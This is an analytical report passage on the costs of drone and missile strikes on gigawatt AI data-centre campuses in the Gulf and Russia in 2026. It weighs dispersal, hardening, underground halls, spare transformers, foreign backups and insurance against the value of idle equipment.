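A gigawatt campus costs at least $50 billion, counting both the servers and the infrastructure around them, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal article. Written off evenly over five years, that comes to

$50 billion ÷ (5 × 365 days) ≈ $27 million a day

for the whole campus. If a strike idles a tenth of it for six months, the owner has paid about $0.5 billion for capacity that did nothing. The saving on electricity hardly changes this. A tenth of the campus draws 100 MW, which at $60 a megawatt-hour costs about $0.15 million a day, against $2.7 million for the idle equipment.

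Five years is a reasonable life for accelerators but a short one for buildings and transformers. If $35 billion of the total lasts five years and the other $15 billion lasts twenty, the daily cost falls to about $21 million. Either way, the daily cost excludes repairs and the profit the owner expected to earn from the campus.

The owner can also avoid part of the loss by moving undamaged accelerators to a building with power, as Yandex says it did with its supercomputers. Accelerators are expensive enough to justify considerable effort. But the owner needs a building with spare power, and in 2026 many companies lacked enough power for the accelerators they already had.

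According to The Straits Times, the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE is supposed to cost $30 billion, not $50 billion. No published source explains the difference. Rising prices can account for only a little of it. Linesight estimates that the main power and cooling equipment will cost 8% to 19% more at the end of 2026 than at the start of 2024, but $50 billion is two-thirds more than $30 billion. More likely the two figures cover different things. Reuters calls Stargate UAE a "compute cluster", so the $30 billion may leave out some of the buildings or the power supply, or it may be the 2025 budget for an earlier generation of chips. Companies also measure a gigawatt differently, with some counting all the power a site draws and others only what reaches the servers.

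The cost of a strike to the owner depends more on today's price of replacing the equipment than on the original budget, which favours the higher figure. At $30 billion, an idle campus would cost about $16 million a day, and leaving a tenth of it idle for six months would cost $0.3 billion. Much less than a gigawatt is at stake in Abu Dhabi for now, because the first 200 MW were due to start up only in 2026. Leaving that fifth of the cluster idle would cost between $3 million and $5.5 million a day.

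### One large target or many small ones

The Hindustan Times article argues that AI sites are "easier targets" than older data centres because they are larger and concentrate more money in one place. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, likewise told Stokel-Walker that data centres are huge buildings full of expensive equipment, often in remote places. Others think a campus's size protects it, because its halls stand apart and work independently, so a hit should disable only one. The full UAE campus was planned for 5 GW on 26 square kilometres, or about five square kilometres per gigawatt.

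The strike record gives little evidence that larger sites are easier to hit. Drones stopped operations at Sasovo, which drew only about 12 MW, and Iran's drones struck two separate Amazon buildings in one night. Long-range weapons can evidently already hit small data centres, so a larger one would be little easier to hit. Size could even help the defender, because air defences that cover only a small area protect more value when it is concentrated there. This helps only if the defences work, and the Moscow refinery burned in June 2026 despite some of the densest air defence in Russia.

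The stronger argument is that a site worth $50 billion gives an attacker a reason to come back with more drones. Ukraine sent drones back to the refineries that mattered most, and landed more hits per strike as the campaign went on. Nobody can say how many drones an attacker would send at a $50 billion site, because none has tried to shut one down. The nearest case is Ras Laffan, which Iranian missiles hit twice within two days.

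However, several large plants with parallel units lost only a fraction of their capacity. Missiles disabled two of the 14 trains at Ras Laffan, and the Kstovo refinery kept four of its five distillation units running. The Russian data centres that stopped completely were much smaller than a gigawatt campus. The one at Vladimir drew about 40 MW, so losing an equivalent block would reduce a gigawatt campus's capacity by 4%.

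That holds only if the rest of the campus can keep running, which it often cannot on the first day. Fires stopped all of Habshan, although most of its trains were fit to restart soon afterwards. The power cut at Amazon's UAE sites also stopped undamaged servers. A two-day shutdown of an entire gigawatt campus would cost about $55 million in idle equipment, which is tolerable for an owner of that size. The length of a shutdown depends on whether firefighters and engineers can isolate the damaged hall and switch the others back on. Published accounts of campus designs rarely include this information.

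Repeated strikes would be harder for a campus to absorb, because data halls take longer to repair than distillation columns. By the arithmetic applied earlier to Russia's refineries, if a plant is hit once a month and each repair takes two weeks, half a unit is out on average. If a campus is hit once a month and each hall takes six months to repair, six halls are out on average, or 30% of a twenty-hall campus. The true figure would be a little lower, because some strikes would hit halls already out of service.

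An owner can use interception rates to turn this into a rough guide. Suppose 20 drones attack once a month, as in the earlier calculation for a single plant.

| Interception rate | Average hits a month | Halls out of service, of 20 | Cost of idle equipment a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0 | about 9 | $12 million |
| 97% | 0.6 | about 3 | $4 million |
| 99% | 0.2 | about 1 | $1.5 million |

The table accounts for hits on halls that are already out of service. It assumes that each hit stops a whole 50 MW hall for six months, which is probably too pessimistic for a small warhead, and that nothing the halls share is damaged, which is too optimistic for a large raid. An owner with enough spare equipment to repair a hall in two months would cut the losses to roughly a third in the lower two rows and to a little under half in the top row.

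The modular design therefore protects a campus well against a single raid but much less against a campaign. A gigawatt campus could lose a hall or two and still earn nearly as much as before, as Ras Laffan could have done with its 12 undamaged trains if the strait had been open. Under monthly raids, fewer halls would run each month until repairs caught up with the damage, as at the Russian refineries of late 2026. Iran had fewer weapons to spare after March 2026 than Ukraine had drones that autumn, and its strikes on Amazon were isolated. Even so, Bahrain's second zone failed about a month after its first, long before a chiller or switchboard ordered in March could have arrived.

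## Late 2026: dispersing, hardening and relocating AI campuses

The United Arab Emirates planned to put five gigawatts of AI computing on one site in Abu Dhabi. By September 2026, six months after the first Iranian strikes, officials were working on a plan to spread most of that capacity across several sites around the country, some of them underground, six people familiar with the project told Reuters. This is the clearest case so far of a government redesigning a giant AI campus because of air attacks.

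### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the first gigawatt of an AI campus in the Emirates in May 2025, during President Trump's visit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), this first phase would be the largest AI data centre outside the United States, and the full campus would reach 5 GW. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser, is the controlling owner of G42, which leads the project. In return for access to Nvidia's chips, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres.

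The campus was to cover 26 square kilometres, but little of it had a firm schedule. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, was to start with 200 MW by the end of 2026, with G42 paying for the buildings. OODA Loop's *OpenAI commits to giant U.A.E. data center in global expansion* noted at the time that the rest of the campus was not final. The redesign mostly affects halls that nobody had started to build, so it is less drastic than it sounds.

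In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released their video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It showed a map of the site's purported location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Emirati officials had already begun reviewing their plans soon after the first strikes, so the video probably did not cause the review.

Four of the six sources in The Straits Times's report on the new plan said that the project would probably become a network of data centres across the Emirates. Three mentioned interceptors and jamming equipment, and one mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Two said that officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Construction of the first gigawatt would continue on the original site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters could not establish how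 close the plan was to final approval, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. The sources also expected the first gigawatt to go ahead, so the reply does not really contradict them.

OpenAI's part is less clear. The Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times reported in September that OpenAI had not signed a lease at the campus and that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI had just told Reuters that it was making "good progress" in the Emirates. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, while the company was seeking money from Gulf investors for a very large funding round.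 *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes agreements covering government services, investment analysis and a five-year partnership to sell OpenAI's models to Emirati organisations. The government project runs on accelerators inside the country. None of the published descriptions mentions a lease.

Both accounts can be true. OpenAI can sell its models in the Emirates, using modest computing power there, without promising to rent a gigawatt. If it never signs, G42 will own the halls and need another tenant.

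The first 200 MW did not seem to have opened by early December 2026. Khazna, G42's data centre company, said in the autumn that they would come online in the fourth quarter. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a press release of 17 November, still described them as due in 2026. No outlet seems to have reported an opening since.

### Spreading the halls out

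Dispersal limits how much one attack can stop. A fire or a power cut can halt a whole site, as at Habshan. A similar shutdown of a 5 GW campus would idle about $137 million of equipment a day, at $50 billion a gigawatt. If the same capacity were split equally across five sites, shutting down one would idle a fifth of that.

Sites dispersed within the Emirates would still all be within a few hundred kilometres of Iran. Yandex had spread its data centres over several Russian regions, but drones hit three of them in four days. Its other sites helped it recover but did not prevent the second and third strikes. Dispersal within the Emirates would therefore help more against a single raid than against repeated attacks.

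Dispersal also makes each site harder to defend. Suppose the Emirates can spare four short-range batteries, each of which stops half of the drones that reach it. If all four protected one campus, they would stop 94% of the drones, and a raid of 20 would score one or two hits. If each protected a different campus, the same raid on any one campus would score about ten. The real difference would be smaller, because batteries at one site can fail together and because fighters and long-range missiles would stop most drones earlier. But a government with few batteries would still have to choose between protecting one site well and protecting several thinly.

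The other objection to dispersal is cost. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, points out that every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and that smaller clusters are weaker for training. A signal takes about two milliseconds to cross 200 km of fibre and return, compared with a few millionths of a second within a hall, so engineers would have to design training runs that exchange results less often. Distance affects serving models to users much less, and a large part of the campus's purpose is to serve Emirati ministries and companies, so the Emirates would lose less from dispersal than a company that wanted one enormous training cluster.

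Zanon reports that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. A grid can usually deliver that much power more easily to several sites than to one, but the extra lines and substations also need protection. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads cyber security for the Emirati government, told a conference in November that planners must secure data centres from the first design drawing, including their substations, cable routes and undersea links, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026).

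### Russia's guidance: nets, screens and concrete

Russia's Digital Development Ministry recommended many of the same measures. On 21 October, a week after drones hit Sberbank's site at Balakovo, it circulated recommendations that divide data centres into three classes: K1 for strategic sites, K2 for economic ones and K3 for corporate ones. TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026), which relies on Kommersant, lists nets, jamming equipment, camouflage, underground halls and shock-wave protection for servers, power and cooling. The ministry confirmed that it had sent the document to the organisations concerned. The measures for each class are not public, though strategic sites presumably have the most.

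Camouflage looks like the weakest of these ideas. Yandex blurred its data centres on its own maps, but drones still found them. A building that has stood in one place for years appears in many satellite images that its owner cannot edit.

The evidence for nets and screens is better, though most of it comes from refineries and from the firms that sell them. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute told Stokel-Walker that operators could put screens around exposed equipment such as generators and ventilation units, and that nets also make a site harder to observe from the air. A screen protects a server hall less well than an oil tank if the explosion starts a fire outside and the fans draw in the smoke, so screens would work best with filters, liquid cooling or fans that staff can stop quickly.

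Similarly, blast-resistant concrete keeps out fragments and pressure but doesn't prevent power failures, which caused much of the early disruption to services in the Emirates and at Sasovo. The extra backup systems in the Emirati plan may therefore matter more than the concrete. They help only if each hall has its own supply on a separate circuit, so that it can keep running while firefighters cut power to the hall next door.

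### What protection would have to prevent

Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at the Russian firm KAMA FLOW, told Kommersant that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections might add 5% to 10% to the cost of a data centre. He compared this with losing 87% of the data centre's cost and months of work. Neither figure comes with a published calculation. He was also talking about Russian data centres, which are far smaller than a gigawatt.

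On a $50 billion campus, 5% to 10% is $2.5 billion to $5 billion. Protection on that scale pays for itself if

losses without protection − losses with protection > cost of protection

The table shows how much it would have to prevent over the campus's life, assuming twenty equal halls and equipment written off over five years.

| Loss prevented | Size of each loss | Number needed to justify $2.5 billion | Number needed to justify $5 billion |
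|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campus idle for a day | $27 million | 91 | 183 |
| One hall idle for six months | $250 million | 10 | 20 |
| One hall burnt out, losing 87% of its value | $2.2 billion | 1.1 | 2.3 |

A single raid is unlikely to cause losses this large. If two drones out of 20 got through and each stopped a hall for six months, screens that made half of the hits harmless would save $250 million, a tenth of the lower estimate. But a campaign of monthly raids of the same size, against a defence that stops 97% of drones, would produce about 36 hits in five years. Making half of them harmless would save about $4.5 billion, close to the higher estimate.

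An owner has to multiply that saving by the probability of such a campaign. If the probability is one in five, the expected saving is $0.9 billion, which is less than either version of the protection costs. If it is three in five, the expected saving is $2.7 billion, slightly more than the cheaper version costs.

However, Chustuzian's percentages probably overstate the cost for an AI campus. A net's cost depends on the area it covers, not the value of what is underneath, and accelerators make each square metre of an AI hall far more expensive than an ordinary server room. If buildings, power and cooling make up $15 billion of the $50 billion, and protection adds 5% to 10% to that part only, the bill would fall to between $0.75 billion and $1.5 billion. At the lower figure, a one-in-five chance of a five-year campaign would justify buying the protection.

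The calculation leaves out fires that spread from hall to hall, which would strengthen the case for protection. It also leaves out the risk to people. The drones that hit Balakovo killed a woman in the town, and an owner with hundreds of staff on site has reason to build shelters for them, whether or not it protects the accelerators.

### Jammers and interceptors

Security analysts told EnterpriseAM that jammers are among the cheaper measures and missile defence among the most expensive. All of these measures cost little compared with the $50 billion campus. A hundred Patriot interceptors, without their radars and launchers, would cost about $370 million, or 0.7% of that. Ten thousand interceptor drones at an assumed $5,000 each would cost $50 million.

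The harder things to get are trained crews, deliveries from a short list of makers, and permission to fire. Permission should be easy in Abu Dhabi, given who controls G42. Most other owners would have to ask a government that has its own cities, air bases and power stations to protect, and any interceptor parked at a data centre cannot be used elsewhere. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM that data centres are soft targets and that hardening them makes the economics of building in the Gulf look more uncertain. (He has opposed building American AI data centres in the region since before the war, for other reasons.)

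G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, have announced plans to harden their sites but have given no details. Such defences have a mixed record. The Emirates stopped most drones in the spring of 2026, but the Moscow refinery burned despite its protection.

### Underground halls

Rock or several metres of earth can protect servers from weapons that would wreck an ordinary roof. Companies in the United States, China and Europe already run data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves. The Emirates are mostly flat desert, but Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and north-east, have mountains.

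Heat makes a full gigawatt much harder to bury. If cooling water warms by 10°C as it passes through the halls, the pumps must bring out about 24 tonnes of it every second, and equipment at the surface must then release the heat to the air. The chillers or cooling towers, the substation and the power lines would therefore stay outside and need their own protection. Repairing them could still take most of a year, but the accelerators below, which cost more, would survive.

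Nobody has published a price for an underground campus of this size. Oleksandr Olshansky, who runs the hosting company MiroHost, told Stokel-Walker that real protection might mean going deep underground, which he considered hardly realistic. A state with oil money might see it differently. Even so, the Emirati plan as Reuters described it seems sensibly modest. A military data centre of a few megawatts inside a mountain needs only a few hundredths of a tonne of cooling water a second for each megawatt, and a government that would never accept losing those records has no cheap alternative close to home.

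The strike record offers little help here, since none of the data centres known to have been hit was underground.

### Spare parts

Spare parts can cut repairs after an attack from a year to weeks. In November, the Dubai delivery company Aramex started a service that moves transformers, chillers and server racks to data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere, and supplies spare parts once the centres are running, according to EnterpriseAM's *Adnoc Gas has a potential new buyer for the extra gas* (2026).

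Electrical spares are probably the best value of the measures listed. Suppose one transformer supplies a tenth of a gigawatt campus, costs $10 million and takes two years to replace. Losing it without a spare would idle $2 billion worth of equipment time, so a spare is worth buying if the chance of needing it is above half a per cent. Equipment failures, floods and lightning might put the chance above that even without a war.

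Spare accelerators lose value quickly in storage, unlike transformers, which stay nearly as good as new. A rack of accelerators weighs about 1.75 tonnes in its crate and can be worth several million dollars. A $3 million rack depreciated over five years loses about $600,000 a year in a warehouse. It therefore makes sense to store spare power and cooling equipment, but to divert new servers from other sites when a hall burns.

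The oil industry's experience supports keeping spares, since Aramco got parts from local suppliers in 2026 while Russian refiners waited months for theirs. A spare stored beside the transformer it is meant to replace can burn with it, and a spare built for one project may not fit another. Dispersal would reduce the risk of losing both to the same fire, and a standard design for all the Emirati sites would make spares interchangeable. One small stock could then cover the whole network, provided it is already in the country when the Strait of Hormuz closes.

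### Backups in other countries

MiroHost kept most of its clients online after losing its Kyiv building because it had reserved capacity abroad, which required roughly doubling its computing power. Olshansky thinks two copies are always better than one, however well protected that one is.

He is right about data. Amazon's and Yandex's customers lost records that a second copy elsewhere would have saved, and storage is cheap. Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox told Stokel-Walker that cloud providers already let customers spread their work over distant regions, but that many customers do not because of the extra cost and complexity. That was a reasonable risk when the main danger was equipment failure, such as a broken air conditioner.

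Doubling a gigawatt campus would cost another $50 billion. No owner is likely to leave a second campus idle, so in practice a foreign backup means busy sites that would have to pause training to take on the serving work. That suits a company with campuses on several continents better than it suits the Emirates. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the first gigawatt will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced AI. A backup in Frankfurt would keep those services running, but a government that wants the work done at home would lose the independence it was paying for.

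### Investors and insurers

There has been no broad halt to construction in the Gulf since the strikes on Amazon's data centres. In September Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of investment in Gulf technology by 2030, of which $2 billion was new. Amazon plans up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2028. In July the American government allowed G42 and American companies in the Emirates to receive advanced chips without export licences, which made the country a more attractive place to build despite the war.

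New commitments look less certain than projects already under way. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the region, told EnterpriseAM that several international developers had described their boards as more cautious about further investment there. He said that at the start of the year he would have put the Middle East a couple of steps ahead of Europe for growth, but that he would now wait and see. He also warned against blaming everything on Iran, because investors were already unsure whether Gulf data centres would find enough customers.

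The danger also remains. In October, Iran threatened investors as well. Houthi attacks forced the postponement of Saudi Arabia's main investment conference. After deadly missile attacks on Riyadh, airlines cancelled about 94% of scheduled departures from the city's airport between 10 and 27 October, according to EnterpriseAM's *Airfield of dreams*.

Insurance has become sharply more expensive, though no published figure shows by how much. Ordinary property policies generally exclude war, so an owner has to buy separate cover. An extra premium of 1% a year on a $50 billion campus would be $500 million, about a twentieth of the owner's annual depreciation. A busy campus could afford that, but a half-empty one would struggle to. Over five years the premium would total $2.5 billion, the same as the cheaper version of Chustuzian's protection. If insurers cut the rate by a full point for a hardened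 site, the savings over that period would cover the cost of the nets and screens even if no attack came. It is not publicly known whether insurers offer a discount close to that size, and after their losses in Russia they have had little reason to.

Other countries hope to attract hesitant companies. Two Egyptian companies, Hassan Allam Digital Infrastructure and A15, committed an initial $400 million to data centres over the summer, partly to take business from the Gulf. Gulf investors are also building abroad. Qatar's state-backed AI company and the investment firm Brookfield are putting £2.5 billion into a data centre beside the Drax power station in northern England, more than 3,000 km from Iran. They chose the site because it already has a grid connection, which should let the first 100 MW open by early 2028. The grid connection is enough to explain the choice, though the war may have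 made it easier.

### Out of missile range

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that the United States and China have more room than the Gulf states to build far from likely war zones. A campus in the middle of the United States is thousands of kilometres beyond the reach of the one-way attack drones and missiles that hit Abqaiq, Ras Laffan and the Amazon sites. A rival could hit it with intercontinental missiles, but data centres would be a minor concern in a war fought with those weapons.

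Distance does not protect a campus from small drones launched nearby. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Small drones carry far less explosive than a Shahed, and anyone using them in the United States would have to prepare the attack there and risk arrest. A raid on that scale would probably damage equipment in one or two halls without closing the campus. No American campus is known to have suffered an attack of this kind.

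The owner of an American campus can do little about a drone in the air. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious crime, and the Communications Act bans the private use of jammers. Congress has given counter-drone powers to certain government agencies, but not to private data centre operators. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can give warning, but a drone launched from a few kilometres away arrives within minutes, possibly before the police.

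That leaves measures that need nobody's permission, such as screens around exposed equipment, power circuits that staff can isolate hall by hall, and stored transformers. Based on the arithmetic for a $50 billion campus, spending the full 5% to 10% would be very hard to justify in a place where nobody has attacked a campus, but the spare transformer would still be worth buying.
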